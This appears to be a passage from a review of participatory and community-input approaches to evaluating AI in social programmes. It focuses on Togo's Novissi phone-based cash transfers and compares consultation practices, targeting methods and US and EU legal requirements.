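Kahn and Kohli (2024) make the wider argument in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, a short paper for a December 2024 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Social impact evaluations try to measure what a system does to people and society. Kahn and Kohli point out that nearly 60 domain experts wrote one framework for these evaluations without experiential experts. They argue that evaluations need both groups, each answering the questions it knows most about. Drawing on Togo, they also suggest a missing category, which is how AI changes relationships between people.

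They compare this to building an aeroplane, where engineers make sure it flies safely and passengers judge whether it is comfortable. In these terms, the first interviews in Togo went badly because the team was asking passengers about engineering. But the comparison gives passengers no say in whether to build the plane or where it should go, and people affected by an algorithm may care most about the equivalent decisions.

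The paper ends with five open questions:

1. Are there other kinds of experts besides domain experts and experiential experts?
2. How should evaluators work out which experts they need, how many, and what to ask each of them, and who decides?
3. How can people without technical training give useful input, and when do they need to understand the technical details?
4. What counts as a harm, which harms matter most, and who decides?
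5. What should happen when experts disagree, either within a group or between groups?

The picture cards and stories from Togo partly answer the third question. The fifth is harder because the two design cases don't test it. A programme can both delete records and hide payment messages. Prior consent in an emergency would be a better test. Privacy scholars might insist on it even if it delayed payments, while many of the recipients GiveDirectly interviewed wanted faster aid.

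Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) raise a similar concern about who decides in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, though they were not replying to Kahn and Kohli. They doubt that better evaluation can solve this kind of problem. A general-purpose system's effects depend on where and how people use it, so evaluators cannot predict them well from a list of possible harms. Some harms also have no common scale. For example, developers can make a language model work better in an Indigenous language by collecting more data in that language, but some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about controlling their cultural knowledge. Berman and colleagues think the community should lead such decisions. They want lasting, representative bodies to oversee AI systems first, with evaluations as one source of information for those bodies.

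The point about prediction applies less to Novissi than to a chatbot. Novissi had one purpose in one country, so interviews in a few villages could reveal a lot about what might go wrong. Kahn's method therefore probably suits aid programmes better than the general-purpose systems she and Kohli extend it to. The point about power applies to both. Villagers could explain their fears to Kahn's team in 2023, but nobody was obliged to act on them, and adding experiential experts to an evaluation does not create that obligation. Berman and colleagues do not explain how to create it, and leave practical recommendations for other work.

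Kahn's later work with other researchers moves towards binding rules. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) proposed a workshop at a conference in Yokohama that spring, with Kahn among its 12 organisers. One topic was how public agencies could write participation into contracts with AI suppliers, for instance by requiring them to hold community workshops. An agency could enforce such a contract, although a supplier could hold every workshop and ignore what people said there. The organisers also concede that there is limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI.

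### The unpublished research

Two pieces of Kahn's work on Togo still seem to be unpublished as of December 2026. One is her dissertation on data privacy and social cohesion in digital aid. The other is a paper, "Digital Social Protection and Social Cohesion: The Role of Human Intermediaries in Rural Togo", which she lists as submitted and presented at Oxford in October 2024. The intermediaries are presumably the people who help others register or collect their money. Kahn and Kohli cite the paper when arguing that evaluations should consider how technology changes relationships within a community, but they give none of its results.

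In 2023, Kahn's team interviewed 56 people about Novissi and digital aid, separately from the privacy interviews. The results could matter a good deal for her recommendations, because this group may have had more to say about being refused, whom people turned to for help, and what that help cost them.

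## How participation has worked elsewhere and what rules require

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania ran a project to identify children at high risk of abuse and offer them support. The project team tried to address community concerns by making the model technically simpler, but this did little for trust or understanding. People cared more about whether staff would treat the family with respect once the model had picked out a child, and whether practical help such as nappies and meals would arrive.

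Erin Dalton, director of the county's Department of Human Services, described the project on 29 July 2024 at an online session on participatory algorithm design. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-hosted the session, and Kahn was a panellist. Dalton said that next time she would spend less time on the model and more on benefits, risks and respectful treatment, according to the US General Services Administration's official notes, *Open Government in Action* (2024).

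Kahn's team had made a similar mistake in Togo when it started with questions about phone records. But the Allegheny case also suggests that people want to be heard, which Kahn's proposals mostly leave out because they concentrate on data and screens. If a cash programme turns a woman down, she may care more about whether anyone will listen to her than about how long the operator keeps her records.

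The evidence from Allegheny is thin. Dalton was describing her own department's work, and the notes don't record how many people she consulted, how she judged their trust, or any change to the support itself.

San José, California, used automatic number plate readers and gunshot detection, which some people saw as a "privacy nightmare". The city held multilingual meetings in underserved areas, worked with nonprofits that residents already trusted, and published both the feedback and data on how it used the systems. A city representative reported that trust had grown. The notes include no example of a system that the city gave up because residents objected, so it is unclear whether residents could have refused one.

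The Census Bureau's case is a clearer example of how outside comments can change an algorithm. The bureau added random noise to its published statistics from the 2020 census to protect people's answers. A setting called the privacy-loss budget controlled how much, and a bigger budget meant more accurate figures but less privacy. Between 2019 and 2023 the bureau released eight sets of demonstration data and used the responses to adjust the algorithm's settings. But the people who can judge a demonstration dataset are mostly professional users of statistics, so a farmer in Togo would need something more like Kahn's stories to comment on.

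The panel discussed who decides on participation and how communities can hold designers to account, though the notes don't attribute these remarks to individual speakers. Several panellists, including Kahn, later helped organise the 2025 workshop on public-sector AI. In their workshop proposal, Saxena and colleagues warn of "pseudo-participation". One of their examples of making consultation binding is Amsterdam, where suppliers must show how they will engage citizens, although the city was still testing how to judge their answers. Another is a set of local laws in the United States that put police purchases of surveillance technology under public oversight. At least 20 jurisdictions had passed such a law by 2021, and the laws had slowed purchases, whereas most of the workshop's examples don't show an effect on decisions.

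### Letting neighbours choose

A government could also skip the algorithm and ask villagers to choose who gets the money. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared this approach with phone-based selection and a household survey in Cox's Bazar, a poor district in southern Bangladesh. Blumenstock is again a co-author, so developers of the phone method were among those testing it.

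The researchers listed about 106,000 households in 201 villages and measured the consumption of 5,006 of them in detail. With consent, they obtained measures of phone use from the four mobile operators and trained a model to predict consumption. In each of 180 neighbourhoods, they also brought together 12 to 25 residents to rank households from poorest to richest. They then checked how many of the poorest 21 per cent each method would have found, including a survey-based proxy means test.

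| Method | Share of the poorest 21% found | Extra cost per household screened |
|---|---|---|
| Household survey (proxy means test) | 52% | $1.25 |
| Phone records with machine learning | 32% | about zero |
| Community meeting | 26% | $2.33 |
| Lottery | 21% | not estimated |

The community meetings did only slightly better than a lottery and cost the most. The $2.33 figure excludes residents' time, which would add about 94 per cent for the households that took part.

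Residents may have judged need by something other than consumption. The organisers had asked them to find the households with the lowest socioeconomic status, and residents at the meetings were more likely to choose widows and widowers than the phone model or the survey was. But this can explain only part of the result, because the meetings still did no better than the phone model when the researchers compared each ranking with people's own sense of how poor they were.

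People nevertheless preferred the meetings. In October 2024 the team surveyed 1,100 households in villages that had received money through both methods. Respondents were 27 percentage points more likely to be satisfied with the community process than with the phone-based one, and 35 points more likely to call it fair. Aiken and colleagues give good reasons to treat this comparison with caution. The community payments were more recent, and residents had attended a meeting about them, whereas the team had told people almost nothing about how the phone method worked. But the phone-based payments were about $300, compared with about $9 for the community ones, which should have helped the phone method's reputation. Earlier experiments had mixed results. People in Indonesia were happier with community selection, while people in Niger thought a survey was more legitimate.

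A more accurate method is therefore not necessarily one that people accept more readily. This doesn't mean Togo should have held village meetings, because the people Kahn interviewed were afraid of their neighbours knowing about their money, and a public ranking requires neighbours to discuss it. The Bangladesh team also asked households in private to rate one another, which found 31 per cent of the poorest. Much of the improvement came from people's ratings of themselves. Without those, the figure was 28 per cent, hardly better than the meetings.

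Nobody has compared the community method with the phone method in Togo, but Aiken and colleagues compared phone records with a survey there. For a programme the size of the one GiveDirectly funded, they estimate that the cost of surveying every household would have reduced the average payment from $82 to $78. After allowing for this, they found that the phone method achieved 68 per cent of the benefit of perfect targeting and the survey 66 per cent. The calculation favours the phone method because it leaves out households with no matching phone records.

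Residents replaced the algorithm in the Bangladesh study, whereas Kahn proposes that they help shape it. No experiment has yet tested whether a phone-based programme works better when its designers first consult the people it will score.

### When governments ask for comments

Many governments consult the public on AI by posting a document online and inviting comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) studied three such consultations and found that few people took part and officials did little with the comments.

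Australia's consultation on responsible AI received 510 submissions, and a US request for comments on models whose weights anyone can download received 326. Colombia's consultation on its national AI roadmap received 73, more than half of them from academics. It lasted just over a week, and the ministry published the final roadmap six days after it closed, with no sign of what the comments had changed. The US request contained 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few.

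Aaronson and Moreno's evidence on responsiveness matters more than the low response rate they emphasize, which was under one per cent of each population. One per cent is a harsh standard, because in Australia it would mean more than a quarter of a million submissions, and no ministry needs that many to find out what worries people. On responsiveness, they found no documents showing how comments had altered policy in the United States or Colombia. Australia did better than their overall verdict suggests. It held roundtables and a town hall, published a reply that addressed particular submissions, and set up a temporary expert group on safeguards.

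Kahn's fieldwork avoided some of these problems because her team went to people who would not have found an online form. A programme designer can probably learn more from her 32 privacy interviews than from several hundred submissions by people who already follow AI policy, though officials can ignore interviews as easily as online submissions.

### The dispute over token participation

Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, defines participation in *Democratizing AI* (2023) as giving the people most likely to be affected by a system influence over its design and use, including a share in decisions. She thinks it should start before officials have settled on a system, because it is hard to change their minds afterward. She also wants a budget for participation and laws that people can enforce.

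Gilman's main evidence comes from environmental policy. Since 1969, US federal agencies have had to assess the environmental effects of major projects through a process that includes public comment. Studies she cites associate participation with better decisions on average, and agencies have sometimes dropped projects that the public was likely to oppose. This record is longer than any in AI, but the evidence is mostly correlational, and agencies that consult well may also be better run. Gilman acknowledges that the good results depend on the quality of the process.

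She also describes tenants in Brooklyn whose landlord planned to replace their keys with facial recognition. The tenants were not invited to take part in the design, but they stopped the plan through organised protest and a formal complaint.

Critics worry about inviting people to participate without giving them power. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They note that people already do a great deal of unpaid work for machine learning, such as labelling pictures to prove they are human. Consultation can also be for show, with experts holding a required workshop and then ignoring it. Sloane and colleagues give the example of international development, where powerful agencies have relied on "manufactured consent" from the communities receiving their help. A foreign-funded cash programme in rural Togo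 closely resembles this example.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, support participation but warn that invitations tend to miss the worst-off, including people who have little time or cannot read well, and that companies can take what a community produces and keep the profits. They also argue that participation cannot replace democratic institutions, because participants in a project lack the right citizens have to hold a government to account. As a contrast, they describe a Māori community in New Zealand that recorded 300 hours of its own language and, because it controlled the data, was able to refuse to give companies the recordings.

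Kahn's method deals well with the objection about who gets left out, since people with little schooling and people whom Novissi had not paid could both take part. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 participatory AI projects and found that they mostly recruited the people who would use a system or label its data, whereas Kahn recruited people affected by the system's decisions. The weak point was her reliance on village committees to find participants, which could have left out anyone on bad terms with local leaders.

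Kahn's method also fits its setting, as Sloane and colleagues say consultation should. It does less to address the burden on participants, who gave up working time while researchers and aid organisations benefited first.

The objection about power remains almost entirely unanswered. The main interviews took place more than two years after rural Novissi began, so villagers could not have stopped it or changed its design. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a survey of participatory AI projects, includes only projects in which participants could influence decisions. The Togo interviews would probably not qualify, but GiveDirectly's work in Malawi might, because recipients' confusion led to changes in the script. There is also a risk that a government will commission a few social impact scenarios and present them as proof that the public agreed.

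Mushkani (2026) responds to the critics in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* by proposing a ledger that links each contribution to a change in the system and to a test that anyone can rerun on later versions. Authorised community representatives could pause particular features, and people could receive continuing credit or pay when their contributions remained useful.

In Togo, a villager warned that the money in an account may belong to the account holder's brother. Engineers could have turned that warning into a test of this kind by adding a relative's savings to a poor person's records and checking whether the model then refused her. They would repeat the check whenever they updated the model, which would make the warning much harder to lose in a report. But Mushkani derived the design from the documents of four urban projects and has not yet shown that it changes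 decisions. Organisations would also have to agree to be bound by the ledger, and the ones that most need that constraint are the least likely to agree.

*Participatory AI* (2025), which draws on the Scandinavian tradition of workplace design, acknowledges that participation may not be enough when power is very unequal and that communities sometimes need ways to resist a system. A villager who needs emergency cash can realistically refuse to share her phone data only if she can qualify some other way. GiveDirectly's household visits in Malawi therefore do more to make refusal possible than another round of interviews would.

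### What the law requires

When the White House session took place, US federal guidance required agencies to consult communities affected by their AI systems, as Deirdre Mulligan of the science office said in her closing remarks. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced that guidance with an Office of Management and Budget memorandum, M-25-21. Agencies must now assess the likely effects of "high-impact" AI before using it, including systems that largely determine access to government benefits. Where appropriate, they must also seek feedback from users and the public, and offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to put these practices in place. It covers federal agencies, so it would not bind a county or a foreign government.

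The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems that decide eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system, including who could be harmed and how people can complain. The Act encourages public bodies to involve representatives of affected groups but does not require it. Article 86 gives people the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. An explanation may help them challenge a decision, but Article 86 does not itself create a right to appeal.

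The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for benefit systems. When applicants can rely on them therefore depends on the outcome of that proposal.

Neither set of rules governs a Togolese programme. Togo's own data protection law, in place since October 2019, six months before Novissi began, gives people rights to see and correct their data. The Economic Community of West African States, to which Togo belongs, also adopted an act in 2010 against basing decisions with legal effects solely on automated profiling. Refusing someone emergency cash may or may not count as a legal effect. Data protection rights apply to individuals and don't give a village any say in whether the government should use phone records at all.

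The Core Humanitarian Standard, revised in 2024, comes closer to what Kahn wants. It commits aid organisations to letting people take part in decisions that affect them and to dealing with their complaints. But it is voluntary, and a villager cannot take an organisation to court for breaking it. Gilman would regard this as the central weakness, because she thinks participation needs "hard law" to have real influence.

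### Public input and AI safety

Some AI safety researchers also seek public input, but usually on how a general-purpose model should behave. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which used public input to write principles for a chatbot, in the same table as a community project on translation for African languages. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) groups Anthropic's project with the PRISM Alignment Dataset, a collection of people's judgements of chatbot answers, and with projects on particular public uses of AI. A chatbot's uses are far more open-ended than a cash programme's, so participants find its harms harder to foresee. *ONION* (2025) divides participation into layers for specific tasks, for whole fields such as aid, and for the underlying general model. Kahn's work belongs to the first two layers, and most of the safety work belongs to the third. At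 every layer, an organisation can still adopt the suggestions it likes while keeping control of the agenda, a problem that *The urban right to AI* raises about participation in general.
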